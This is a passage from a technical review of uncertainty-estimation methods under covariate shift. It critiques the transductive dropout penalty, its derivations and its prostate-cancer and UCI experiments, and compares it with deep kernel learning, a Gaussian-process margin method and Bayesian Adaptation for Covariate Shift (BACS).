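    adjust f and g by one gradient step to reduce
        fit + λ * penalty

to predict at a new x:
    compute g(x), run M passes, report mean(x) and v(x)
```

The pseudocode corrects two formulas in the preprint. Chan and colleagues omit the minus signs from the penalty, although they call it a cross-entropy loss and minimise it. Minimising their formula as written would raise the variance at source inputs and shrink it at target inputs. Their fit term also omits the label y, leaving the squared size of the mean prediction, which a network could minimise by predicting zero for every patient. Both are almost certainly writing errors, since Chan and colleagues describe dropout rates that rise where target inputs are denser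 than source inputs. The van der Schaar Lab lists an implementation in its code repository, where anyone building on the method can check the sign and the fit term.

Chan and colleagues write that the gradients are straightforward to evaluate, which is true for the main network's weights but not for the rate network's. A random deletion either happens or doesn't, so the output has no useful derivative with respect to the dropout rate. Training the rate network therefore requires a smooth approximation to the deletions or another gradient estimator.

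The dropout rate can also change the prediction itself. In Chan and colleagues' formula, weights that are not deleted keep their values, so more deletions make the average output smaller. In their one-dimensional example, the learned rates for source inputs cluster around 0.18. Raising the rate from 0.18 to 0.5 at a target input would multiply the average output of a single linear layer by 0.5/0.82, or 0.61, and there are no target labels to correct the error. Most dropout software avoids this by scaling up the remaining units.

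### The variance that minimises the penalty

Chan and colleagues don't work out which variance their penalty favours at each input, but the algebra is short. Take a narrow interval of width h around x. On average it contains a = n·s(x)·h source points and b = m·t(x)·h target points, where n and m are the total numbers of each. If all of these points have the same variance v, their share of the penalty is

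a log(1 + v) + b log(1 + 1/v) = (a + b) log(1 + v) − b log v

The derivative with respect to v is zero when

(a + b)/(1 + v) = b/v

which gives av = b, and therefore

v = b/a = (m/n) × t(x)/s(x) = (m/n) × r(x)

The penalty is lowest when the variance equals the density ratio times m/n. This is because the variance serves as the odds, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy learns the odds that an input belongs to each class. Transductive dropout in effect trains a density-ratio estimator and uses its output as the uncertainty about y.

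In the running example, n and m are both 50, so the optimal variance is exp(x − 9). At x = 7, where source points are most common, the standard deviation would be 0.37, nearly four times that of the noise. At x = 13 it would be 7.4, although the true curve rises only from 2.6 to 5.2 between those two inputs. An interval extending two standard deviations in each direction at x = 13 would run from about −10 to 20.

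Even these figures are averages over many possible data sets. A typical sample has about eight target points above 13 and no source points in that region. With a = 0, the penalty keeps falling as the variance grows, so a sufficiently flexible network has no finite optimum there.

It helps to compare this with a simple statistical model. Divide the inputs into narrow cells and estimate a separate average label for each one. If the noise variance is σ², the variance of each estimate is

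σ² / (number of source points in the cell)

whereas the variance that minimises the penalty is

(number of target points in the cell) / (number of source points in the cell)

The variances given by the simple model and the penalty both fall as labelled data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should. But the penalty's formula uses the number of target points in place of the noise variance. In the running example, for a cell with ten labelled points and ten target points, the simple model gives a variance of 0.001 and the penalty gives 1.

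The optimal variance grows with the number of target points, although that number doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about the labels. If a hospital doubles its number of unlabelled patients by sampling from the same population, the optimal variance doubles for every patient. If source and target have the same distribution, the optimal variance is m/n everywhere, where m and n are the numbers of target and source points. Dividing each half of the penalty by its number of points would remove m/n from the formula, but the variance would still be 1 when there is no shift.

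### Source density or density ratio

Chan and colleagues also state that a good posterior should give higher variance to whichever of any two target inputs has the lower source density. Their penalty doesn't implement this condition, because it orders inputs by the density ratio.

In the running example, x = 3 and x = 11 are both four units from the source mean, so they have the same source density and the condition would give them equal variance. But the variance that minimises the penalty is 0.0025 at x = 3 and 7.4 at x = 11, about 3,000 times higher. This difference hardly matters here, because 98% of target points lie above x = 7. In that range the source density falls and the ratio rises as x increases, so the condition and the penalty rank points by variance in the same order.

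It matters more when some groups are rare in both populations. Suppose group A makes up 1% of patients in each country, and group B makes up 10% of source patients and 40% of target patients. Of 240,000 labelled source records, about 2,400 come from group A and 24,000 from group B. The condition gives group A the higher variance, which is sensible when the groups are otherwise similar, because group A has a tenth as many labels. The penalty instead gives group B four times the variance of group A.

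Elsewhere in their paper, Chan and colleagues describe the method as increasing uncertainty where target inputs are dense and labelled inputs are sparse, which is closer to the ratio. For an individual patient from group A, source density is the better guide, because the number of similar patients in the target data does not make the prediction for any one of them less certain. A confident error in a dense target region does affect many patients, which is a reason to collect labels there.

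### Units and the choice of conversion

The density ratio has no units, so the variance that minimises the penalty is the same number whether a model's survival-time labels are in years or months. A variance of 1 means a standard deviation of one year if the labels are in years and one month if they are in months. The model with labels in years would therefore give intervals twelve times as wide for the same patient.

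Standardising the labels to a standard deviation of 1 makes the result independent of the units, though the scale is still arbitrary. Another option is to change the predicted tag to v/(c + v), where c is a constant with the units of the label squared. The optimal variance is then c(m/n)r(x), and whoever applies the method has to justify the value of c.

The function that converts variance to a tag matters in the same way. Chan and colleagues allow any increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Replacing v/(1 + v) with 1 − exp(−v) changes the optimal variance to log(1 + (m/n)r(x)). In the running example, this cuts the standard deviation from 7.4 to 2.0 at x = 13 but barely changes it at x = 7.

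Chan and colleagues report that the choice of function made little difference in their experiments. One plausible reason is that all increasing functions put the optimal variances in the same order, and error-prediction AUROC, their main measure of uncertainty, depends only on order. Another is that the rest of the objective kept the variance so far below its optimum that the function's shape hardly mattered. Neither reason suggests that the intervals are the right size.

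### Limits on the variance of a probability

In the cancer study, the model predicts whether a patient will die. Chan and colleagues define v only as the variance of the network's outputs, which could mean either the predicted probability or the raw score behind it, so this is another detail to check in the code. The variance of a raw score has no upper limit, but the variance of a probability is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the passes return 0 and half return 1. If v is the variance of the probability, the predicted tag is at most 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so even the most uncertain target patient would look more like a source patient.

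The limit is lower still when the average probability, μ, isn't 0.5, because the variance can be at most μ(1 − μ). For a patient with a predicted probability of death of 0.9, this limit is 0.09, and the predicted tag is at most 0.083. The variance can exceed 0.09 only if the average moves towards 0.5, so a strong enough penalty would change the prediction as well as its stated uncertainty.

The study has 240,486 American source patients and 10,086 British target patients, so m/n is 0.042. For a type of patient who is equally common in both groups, the optimal standard deviation would be 0.20, or 20 percentage points. The optimal variance would exceed the limit of 0.25 only for patients more than about six times as common in the British data as in the American. But if every training batch contains equal numbers from the two countries, m/n is in effect 1, and the optimal variance exceeds the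 limit for any patient type more than a quarter as common in the British data as in the American.

The variances in the trained model seem to have been much smaller than this. Among the patients it misclassified, the average standard deviation was 0.11, which corresponds to a variance of 0.012. If the penalty used the same quantity, the predicted tag for a typical patient in this group was about 0.01, although the correct tag was 1. Something other than the penalty must have kept the variance low.

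### How the fit term and the penalty weight restrain the variance

One candidate is the fit term, but its effect depends on a detail of the training loss. With the missing y put back, Chan and colleagues' formula compares the label with the mean prediction. Ordinary dropout training compares it with the output of a single random pass, and the average of that squared error is

(y − mean)² + v

Every source point therefore adds its own variance to the loss. When the loss uses only the mean prediction, the fit term doesn't include the variance. A network flexible enough to adjust its mean and variance separately would then reach v = (m/n)r(x) for any positive λ.

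With the ordinary dropout loss, λ does matter. Adding v for every source point to the earlier calculation gives

v² + (1 + λ)v − λ(m/n)r(x) = 0

which has one positive solution. The table shows the resulting standard deviations in the running example, again assuming that the network can set the variance freely at each input.

| x | Density ratio | Penalty alone | Fit plus penalty, λ = 1 | Fit plus penalty, λ = 0.01 |
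|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 13 | 55 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.62 |

The last column looks reasonable for this problem. At x = 11, for instance, the best straight line through the source data misses the true curve by 0.63, a little over two standard deviations. But the result depends on the choice of 0.01, and changing the units of the label would require a different value.

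Choosing λ properly requires labels from the region where the intervals need to be right. To choose it, Chan and colleagues held out 10% of their labelled source patients, selected to resemble the target patients, and searched over a grid of settings. This is a sensible use of the available labels, but it can't test the intervals where there are no source patients. In the running example, 10% of the source data is five points, and even the five with the largest x would usually include only one above x = 11.

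The networks themselves further limit the variance. Both are smooth functions with shared weights, so raising the variance at one input tends to raise it at neighbouring inputs, and source points near the boundary hold down the variance of nearby target points. Chan and colleagues also mention an optional penalty on large weights. These restraints come from the architecture and training settings. The general form of posterior regularisation has a more principled restraint, the divergence from the true posterior, which also applies to predictions at target inputs. Transductive dropout replaces that divergence with a squared error measured only on source points.

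### Whether the result is still a posterior

Zhu and colleagues call the solution of their regularised problem a "post-data distribution" rather than a Bayesian posterior, and note that there may be no model in which Bayes' rule would produce it.

Some penalties do have a Bayesian equivalent. If Ω(q) is the average over q of a fixed function ω(θ), the solution is proportional to p(θ | D) exp(−ω(θ)), which is ordinary Bayesian inference with the prior multiplied by exp(−ω(θ)). A penalty on variance can't be written this way, because its effect on a parameter setting depends on how far that setting's prediction is from the others. In the example with predictions of 3, 4 and 5, the setting that predicted 4 lost probability. If the other two settings had predicted 5 and 6, it would have gained probability.

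Input-dependent dropout departs from Bayes' rule in a separate way. A posterior p(θ | D) is a single distribution over the weights that applies to every patient. In transductive dropout, the chance that a given weight is zero depends on the patient whose outcome the model is predicting, so each input has a different q, and KL[q(θ) || p(θ | D)] is no longer a single number to minimise. Chan and colleagues replace this divergence with a squared loss, citing the equivalence behind ordinary MC dropout. Gal and Ghahramani derived that equivalence for dropout rates that don't depend on the input, and Chan and colleagues don't show that it still holds for rates that do.

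This can make predictions about groups look too certain. Suppose a hospital wants the expected death rate among 100 nearly identical patients, and each patient's predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.10. Under a true posterior, one draw of θ applies to all 100 patients. If the model is wrong about one of them, it is wrong about the others in the same way, so the standard deviation of the group's average is still about 0.10. If the software draws new deletions for each patient, the errors look independent and the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.01. Ordinary MC dropout has the same problem when the software draws new deletions for each patient, but there the user can avoid it by reusing one set.

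Something similar is possible with input-dependent dropout rates. We draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, use the same number for all patients, and delete the weight for any patient whose dropout rate exceeds that number. Each set of random numbers then defines a single function from patients to predictions. Repeating the draw gives a coherent distribution over functions, and nearly identical patients have nearly identical errors.

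The result can be used as a predictive distribution, but it doesn't approximate the posterior over the original network's weights. Chan and colleagues give no prior over such functions from which Bayes' rule could produce it. Intervals can be good without coming from Bayes' rule, but then the only evidence that a standard deviation of 0.10 is the right size comes from comparing predictions with labels.

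### When new target data arrive

Transductive dropout needs target inputs during training, which could be awkward for a hospital that admits new patients every day. Chan and colleagues say that the model need not be retrained for every new prediction, and that retraining is useful only when a substantial amount of new data has shifted further than the original target set.

That works for new patients who resemble those in the target set, because the trained rate network can set a suitable dropout rate for them. For patients further out, the rate network has to extrapolate, just as the main network does. The training data in the running example include hardly any inputs above x = 15, so the dropout rate and the variance may not keep rising beyond that point. A hospital would need a separate check for inputs outside the range of both data sets to know when to retrain.

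Retraining can also change the uncertainty for existing patients without any new labels. Suppose 50 more target points arrive in the running example, from a normal distribution with mean 15 and variance 4. For a patient at x = 11, the standard deviation that minimises the penalty rises from 2.7 to 2.9, because a few of the new points fall nearby. If the implementation averages each half of the penalty instead of summing it, the standard deviation falls to 2.0, because points near x = 11 are now a smaller share of the target data. Under the standard posterior, the standard deviation would not change, because the source labels are the same.

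## What the transductive dropout experiments show

The variance in transductive dropout depends on the label's units and the penalty weight, so judging the quality of its intervals requires labels from the target domain. Chan and colleagues tested the method on the one-dimensional running example, one transfer between countries and three small public data sets.

In the running example, one network used MC dropout and trained on the 50 source points. Another used transductive dropout and trained on the same points plus the 50 target inputs. Their mean curves were similar near the source points. Further to the right, MC dropout's 95% intervals stayed too narrow, while transductive dropout's widened. The learned dropout rates clustered around 0.18 for source points but varied much more among target points.

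The penalty widened the intervals where it was meant to, at least on this sample, but the evidence is a pair of plots. Chan and colleagues knew the true curve and could have counted how many target labels fell inside each set of intervals. They don't report this count, so the wider intervals may be too wide.

### American records and British patients

The main experiment used 240,486 labelled patients from SEER, an American cancer registry programme, and 10,086 target patients from a Prostate Cancer UK programme. The inputs were age, clinical stage, treatment, Gleason score (a grade for how abnormal the tumour looks) and PSA (a blood protein whose level tends to rise with the disease). The British patients were older, with an average age of 70 compared with 66, and had higher Gleason scores, but their cancers were at earlier clinical stages.

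Chan and colleagues compared transductive dropout with seven alternatives. The first three were an ordinary network, MC dropout with a fixed rate of 0.5, and an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The fourth was concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rate but doesn't adjust it to each patient. The fifth was a last-layer method, which is Bayesian only in the network's final layer. The sixth was a simplified version of MixMatch, which predicts labels for the target inputs and trains on blends of examples. The last was transductive dropout without its penalty, so its dropout rates still depended on the input but it didn't use the target inputs.

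All the networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The team used propensity score matching to pick the American patients held out for choosing the settings. This method estimates from a patient's record how likely they are to belong to the target group.

Mortality AUROC in the table is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The ordinary network scored 0.720 on this measure, and the table has no results for it on the others.

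| Method | Mortality AUROC | Error-prediction AUROC | Mean width of 95% interval | Mean standard deviation on errors | Extra patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 | 0.025 | 8 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 | 0.066 | 76 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 8 |
| MixMatch | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Last layer only | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 22 |
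| Transductive, no penalty | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 | 0.068 | 18 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 | 0.110 | 189 |

Transductive dropout had the highest AUROC on both tasks, and its uncertainty was concentrated on its mistakes. Its mean interval width of 0.130 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 if the intervals are roughly normal. On misclassified patients, the average standard deviation was 0.110, more than three times as high. For MC dropout, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.025.

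### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

Error-prediction AUROC is 0.127 higher with transductive dropout than with MC dropout. Input-dependent dropout without the penalty reaches 0.808, so the penalty accounts for 0.049 of the gain, or about two fifths. The other 0.078 does not depend on target data. Much of it may come from replacing the fixed dropout rate of 0.5, because concrete dropout, which learns a rate that is the same for every patient, reaches 0.794.

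The 0.049 difference is probably not due to chance. Chan and colleagues report errors of ±0.009 and ±0.011 for the two scores but do not define them. If these are standard errors and the two estimates are independent, the difference is more than three times its standard error. Under the same assumptions, the penalty's gain in mortality AUROC, 0.025, is a little under twice its standard error.

The penalty has a clearer effect on how uncertainty is distributed across predictions. Adding it cut the mean interval width from 0.197 to 0.130 but raised the standard deviation on errors from 0.068 to 0.110. The penalty's design could well produce this pattern, but widening every interval could not.

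The mortality scores are harder to explain. Input-dependent dropout raised AUROC from an ordinary network's 0.720 to 0.836 without any target data. With only a handful of inputs and over 200,000 labelled patients, an ordinary network should get close to the best possible ranking. The simpler networks may have been trained poorly. The rate network may also have helped to predict mortality, since a higher dropout rate shrinks the main network's average output, which gives the inputs a second way to affect the prediction. A larger ordinary network would have been a useful control.

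### Referring patients near the treatment threshold

The last column of the table comes from a simulated treatment decision. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk of death is above 15%, and refer other patients to a specialist if their 95% interval extends above 15%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% and a standard deviation of two percentage points has an interval of about 6% to 14%, so the doctors do nothing. If the standard deviation is four points, the interval is about 2% to 18%, and the patient sees the specialist.

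Chan and colleagues counted how many patients wrongly classed as low-risk by each model would be correctly reclassified under this rule, assuming that the specialist is always right. The count was 189 with transductive dropout, or 1.9% of the British group, and 76 with concrete dropout, the next best method. Without the penalty it was only 18, although the intervals were wider on average. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit on this measure.

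However, the count doesn't account for how many patients each method referred, which the paper doesn't report. A useless model that gave every patient an interval from 0 to 100% would refer everyone below the threshold, and a specialist who never errs would then catch every missed patient. Finding 189 high-risk patients among 400 referrals would be impressive, but finding them among 4,000 would require the specialist to review 40% of the British group.

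The count also depends on how many patients each model initially missed. Suppose 1,000 patients need treatment. One model identifies 900 unaided and another 50 through its intervals, while a second identifies 700 unaided and another 189 through its intervals. The second gains more from its intervals but still misses 111 patients, against 50 for the first. A fairer comparison would allow every method the same number of referrals and count the high-risk patients it still missed.

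Chan and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 50% threshold and intervals of different sizes, and transductive dropout again gained the most patients. That comparison has the same two weaknesses.

### Three small data sets

The other tests used Breast Cancer, Iris and Wine, three data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Chan and colleagues reduced each to two classes and drew a 20% test set, favouring points towards one end of the first principal component. The selection depends only on the inputs, so the covariate shift assumption holds by construction, which nobody can guarantee for patients in two countries. But the test sets are tiny, with about 30 of the 150 flowers in Iris and 36 of the 178 samples in Wine.

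The table gives error-prediction AUROC with the stated errors.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Iris | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.662 ± 0.033 | 0.063 ± 0.046 | 0.775 ± 0.155 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.794 ± 0.006 | 0.847 ± 0.055 | 0.915 ± 0.050 |
| Ensemble | 0.675 ± 0.007 | 0.571 ± 0.115 | 0.939 ± 0.037 |
| Transductive, no penalty | 0.945 ± 0.026 | 0.657 ± 0.105 | 0.890 ± 0.055 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.975 ± 0.015 | 0.877 ± 0.082 | 0.951 ± 0.034 |

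Transductive dropout ranks first on all three datasets, but its leads of 0.030 on Iris and 0.012 on Wine are well within the stated errors. On Breast Cancer, it is far ahead of the ensemble and MC dropout. Most of that lead remains without the penalty, and the ranges with and without the penalty overlap.

The concrete dropout entry for Breast Cancer is probably a copying error. Its two AUROCs, 0.791 for predicting the class and 0.794 for predicting errors, match the prostate results to the third decimal, and only the errors stated for these values differ. Every other method predicted the class on Breast Cancer with an AUROC of at least 0.95. These figures are from the preprint, so the row is worth checking against the conference version before use.

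### Error prediction may mostly repeat mortality prediction

The two AUROC columns in the prostate table are suspiciously similar. They differ by less than 0.03 for every method and by at most 0.004 for four of the seven, and their correlation across methods is 0.95.

This could happen if the models predicted survival for nearly everyone. If a model gives every patient a risk below 50%, its errors are exactly the patients who died. In that range, its standard deviation also tends to rise with the predicted risk μ, because when the raw score varies by a small fixed amount, the standard deviation of the probability is proportional to μ(1 − μ). That product is 0.05 at a risk of 5% and 0.21 at a risk of 30%. If the standard deviation always rises with risk, an error has a higher standard deviation than a correct prediction exactly when the patient who died had a higher predicted risk than the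 survivor. The two AUROCs are then equal, and the standard deviation provides no information beyond the predicted risk.

Chan and colleagues don't report how many deaths each model predicted, so this remains a conjecture for the prostate data. The Iris results support it. When a model puts every case in one class and its standard deviation rises or falls steadily with the predicted probability, its AUROCs for class and error prediction must either be equal or add up to 1. On Iris, they add up to 1 for three methods: MC dropout (0.937 and 0.063), the last-layer method (0.929 and 0.071) and MixMatch (0.242 and 0.758). MixMatch ranked the flowers' classes far worse than chance, yet it scored higher on error prediction than the ensemble, whose class AUROC was 0.960.

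The experiments lack two useful controls. The simpler one is to score uncertainty by how close the predicted probability is to 50%. The ordinary network can be scored this way even though it has no posterior, so computing the score for every method would show whether the posterior standard deviation adds anything. The second control is based on the penalty, which favours a variance proportional to the density ratio. A separate classifier could be trained to tell American patients from British ones, and its odds used to predict errors. If the odds predicted errors as well as transductive dropout does, there would be little reason to build the comparison between the two populations into the main network.

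The same doubt applies to the paper's account of which patients the models misclassified. These patients had an average age of 74 and an average PSA of 28.6, compared with 70 and 18.4 for all British patients and 66 and 14.8 for the Americans. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models perform poorly on patients who are rare in the training data. But older patients with high PSA are also more likely to die, so if most errors were unpredicted deaths, the misclassified patients would be older and have higher PSA even without any shift. Also, 74-year-olds cannot be scarce among 240,486 American patients with an average age of 66. The paper gives no results on held-out American patients, which would have helped to separate the two explanations and shown how much less accurate the models were on British patients.

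### Calibration

Chan and colleagues conclude that their method improves uncertainty calibration, but error-prediction AUROC measures only how well uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. They report no calibration error, Brier score or log predictive density for any method on the real data, although they had the British patients' outcomes. The intervals are harder to check because nobody observes an individual's true risk, but the death rate among similar patients would provide a partial check. For example, the intervals would be wrong if they all ran from 5% to 15% for 500 similar patients and 30% of those patients died.

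Based on the prostate study, a doctor could reasonably treat a high standard deviation as a reason to look again at a patient, but the study doesn't justify reading a 95% interval literally. It also tested only one transfer, in one direction, with one network architecture.

### Replications and later comparisons

No one seems to have independently replicated these results or compared transductive dropout with newer methods, though a less prominent citing paper may have done so. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (Zhou and Levine, 2021) describes the method but doesn't test it. That paper studies models that adapt after the training data are no longer available, whereas transductive dropout needs source and target data together.

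Later work on similar problems has used different baselines. *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) compares its own networks with deep ensembles and standard posterior approximations. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) have an aim close to that of Chan and colleagues but don't cite them. They compare their adaptive prior only with three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), which outlines the heart in children's ultrasound scans, builds on Slavutsky and Blei's method.

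Chan and colleagues proposed extending the penalty to ensembles, but warned that this would not be simple. The penalty requires the variance of the predictions at every training step, but the members of a deep ensemble normally train separately, so their disagreement is unknown until training ends. Training all ten together would solve this, but would require holding ten networks in memory and coordinating their updates. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) pursues a related idea, but for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't require intervals of the right size.

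## Regularisers that lower uncertainty or disagreement on target data

Several methods use unlabelled target inputs to make a model more certain about those inputs, whereas transductive dropout makes it less certain. These methods usually aim mainly to improve predictions. Unlike transductive dropout, they assume that the target classes are well separated or that target inputs resemble labelled ones.

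### Minimising predictive variance

Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The relation usually weakens with distance, so the predictive variance is small near labelled inputs and large far from them. In this model, the network first converts each input into a few features, and the kernel measures distances between features. Jean and colleagues train both parts together by minimising

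−(1/n) log p(labels | θ) + (α/m) × (sum of predictive variances at unlabelled inputs)

where n and m are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs, θ contains the parameters of the network and kernel, and α is the weight of the penalty.

They prove that this is a case of Zhu and colleagues' posterior regularisation, in which the prior over θ is uniform and q puts all its probability on one value of θ. For that θ, the distribution over functions is the exact Gaussian process posterior. The penalty can therefore lower the variance only by changing θ, mainly in ways that bring the features of unlabelled inputs closer to those of labelled ones.

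With a single labelled input, almost no noise, and a kernel equal to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two sets of features, the posterior variance at distance d from the labelled input is 1 − exp(−d²). If the network moves an unlabelled input's features from a distance of 2 to a distance of 0.5, the variance falls from 0.98 to 0.22 without any new label.

This helps if the two inputs have similar labels, but under domain shift it can hide that the model is extrapolating. In the running example, a flexible network could fold the input axis at x = 11, so that x = 13 has the same features as x = 9. On average only about one source point lies above 11, so fitting the source labels would do little to prevent this. The model would then predict about 3.3 at x = 13, where the true value is 5.2, and its interval there would be as narrow as at x = 9.

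Jean and colleagues split eight UCI regression data sets at random, so the labelled and unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution and the experiments did not test a shift of this kind. Compared with the same model trained on labels alone, the penalty cut the typical prediction error by a median of 4.2% with 100 labels and 5.8% with 300. But with 100 labels the error rose on three of the eight data sets, in one case by 22%.

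They also predicted poverty from satellite images of 3,066 villages in five African countries, using 300 labels. The median error was 15.5% lower than that of an earlier regression method, but it was already 13.8% lower without the variance penalty. These figures measure prediction error and don't show whether the narrower intervals still contained the true values.

### A margin between classes

Kim, Sahu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation*, use a similar model to classify target images. Their method is based on an earlier bound on a classifier's target error, which adds three quantities: the classifier's source error, the largest difference between source and target in how often any two candidate classifiers disagree, and the lowest combined error any candidate achieves on the two domains. If all the candidates are accurate on the source, they rarely disagree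 there, so the second quantity is roughly the highest rate at which any two of them disagree on the target.

Kim and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the source labels and use draws from its posterior as the candidates. They then train the features so that the draws agree on target images. For each target image, the posterior gives every class a score with a mean and a standard deviation, and the penalty is

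max(0, second-highest mean − highest mean + 1 + α × largest standard deviation)

Suppose α = 1.96, the two highest means are 2.0 and 1.2, and the largest standard deviation is 0.5. The penalty is 1.2 − 2.0 + 1 + 0.98 = 1.18. If training changes the means to 3.5 and 0.8 and the standard deviation to 0.3, the gap between the means is 2.7, which exceeds the required 1 + 1.96 × 0.3 ≈ 1.59, so the penalty is zero.

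The target images have no labels, so the class with the highest mean is only a prediction. If it is wrong, the penalty makes the model more confident in the wrong class. Kim and colleagues report accuracy at least comparable with earlier methods on several image benchmarks. They also suggest using the posterior's uncertainty to judge individual predictions, but their training objective lowers that uncertainty on the target images, where people would need it.

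### Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift

Zhou and Levine build a similar belief about the classes into a prior. Their method, Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS), drops the standard model's assumption that the prior on the classifier's parameters θ is independent of the inputs. It has one set of parameters for the distribution of source inputs and another for the distribution of target inputs. The same θ produces the labels in both domains, as covariate shift requires, and the prior on θ depends on the input distributions:

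p(θ | target inputs) ∝ μ(θ) × exp(−αH(θ))

Here μ(θ) is an ordinary prior, H(θ) is the average entropy of the labels that θ predicts for target inputs, and α is a weight. The full model has a second factor for source inputs, but Zhou and Levine set its weight to zero because fitting the source labels already makes predictions there confident.

The entropy factor expresses a belief that each target input has one clear label, even if nobody knows which. A classifier that separates cars from bicycles, for example, will mostly meet images of one or the other. Modelling the whole distribution of target images would be difficult, so Zhou and Levine average the entropy over the m images they have. The posterior then satisfies

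log p(θ | all data) = log μ(θ) + ∑ᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − (α/m) ∑ⱼ H(y | xⱼ, θ) + constant

Suppose three settings of θ are equally probable given the source labels, and their average entropies on the target are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.69. With α = 5, the factor multiplies their probabilities by 0.61, 0.22 and 0.03. After rescaling, the probabilities are 70%, 26% and 4%. The third setting, which gives almost every target image a 50% chance of being a car, has fallen from one third to 4%.

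The factor gives each θ a fixed score, so the result is an ordinary posterior under a changed prior. A penalty on variance does not produce such a posterior.

The BACS factor lowers aleatoric uncertainty but can leave the disagreement between settings of θ intact, whereas the penalties of Jean and Kim reduce that disagreement directly. For example, the factor penalises settings that each give an image a 50% chance of being a car, but hardly affects a pair that give 1% and 99%, because each of those predictions has low entropy. For a numerical label with a fixed noise variance, as in the running example, the entropy is the same for every θ, so the factor has no effect.

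#### The update at test time

Zhou and Levine's BACS saves an approximate posterior during training and uses it in place of the training data when adapting. This would suit a hospital that can share a trained model but not its patients' records.

They train ten networks from different random starts. For each network they record the values that the weights take late in training, and fit an independent normal distribution to each weight. Call the resulting distribution for network k qₖ(θ). When the target images arrive, each network starts at the mean of its qₖ and changes its weights to maximise

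log qₖ(θ) − (α/m) ∑ⱼ H(y | xⱼ, θ)

The final prediction averages the probabilities from all ten adapted networks.

The first term makes some weights harder to move than others. Changing a weight by 0.04 lowers log qₖ by 2 if the weight's standard deviation is 0.02, but only by 0.02 if it is 0.2. The update therefore mainly changes weights that varied a lot late in training.

In the tests on smaller networks, α was 10,000, so lowering the average target entropy by a given amount counted as much as raising the log probability of each of 10,000 labelled images by the same amount. For the larger networks, Zhou and Levine chose α using four types of image corruption that they excluded from the main results. Choosing α this way requires labelled examples of similar shifts, which the researchers in the opening medical case would not have.

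#### Accuracy and calibration

The 2021 tests used image classifiers with 26 or 50 layers. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain corrupted photographs. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, so its shift is more natural.

All four methods in the table average ten networks. The second uses the target images to recompute batch normalisation statistics, the means and variances that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. The third, TENT, also minimises entropy, but it has no posterior term and changes only a small set of scaling parameters, whereas BACS changes every weight. Log loss is the negative log predictive density, so lower is better.

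| Test images | Method | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, most severe | No adaptation | 61.7 | 1.54 | 0.168 |
| | New batch statistics | 86.0 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
| | TENT | 87.3 | 0.44 | 0.029 |
| | BACS | 87.8 | 0.43 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet-C, all levels | No adaptation | 46.0 | 2.79 | 0.073 |
| | New batch statistics | 58.3 | 2.43 | 0.259 |
| | TENT | 62.4 | 1.79 | 0.101 |
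| | BACS | 63.0 | 1.73 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet-R | No adaptation | 40.4 | 3.01 | 0.023 |
| | New batch statistics | 42.8 | 3.02 | 0.170 |
| | TENT | 45.8 | 2.73 | 0.103 |
| | BACS | 47.3 | 2.57 | 0.043 |

BACS has the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On CIFAR-10-C, new batch statistics account for 24 of the 26 points of accuracy gained, and BACS leads TENT by only half a point. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, BACS is less well calibrated, as measured by ECE, than the ensemble without adaptation.

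The ImageNet-C results also show that a model isn't always overconfident under domain shift. With new batch statistics, a single network had an accuracy of 51.5% and an ECE of 0.171, while the ensemble was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.259. Averaging the networks' probabilities cannot raise their average confidence, so if the single networks had been overconfident, the ensemble's higher accuracy should have lowered the ECE. It rose instead, so these models were almost certainly underconfident. Minimising entropy then improved calibration by raising their confidence.

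Lowering uncertainty on target data can make a network too confident. On CIFAR-10-C, running TENT on a single network for five passes through the target images instead of one raised accuracy from 84.3% to 85.2%, but log loss worsened from 0.79 to 0.85. BACS limits this problem by averaging over ten networks, which can still disagree even when each is too confident.

#### What the saved posterior prevents and permits

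Minimising entropy can produce a degenerate network that puts every target image in the same class with complete certainty, because such a network has zero entropy. When Zhou and Levine adapted all the weights without the posterior term, accuracy fell close to zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions. The posterior term prevented this in most cases, but BACS still had near-zero accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast.

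The same term worsened the results when Zhou and Levine adapted networks trained on photographs of house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits. After ten passes, BACS reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble without adaptation. Removing the posterior term raised accuracy to 93.0% and cut the ECE from 0.051 to 0.024, because qₖ had kept the weights too close to the source weights to reach the correct solution. A user cannot tell from the unlabelled images whether a large change in the weights is a good adaptation or a collapse.

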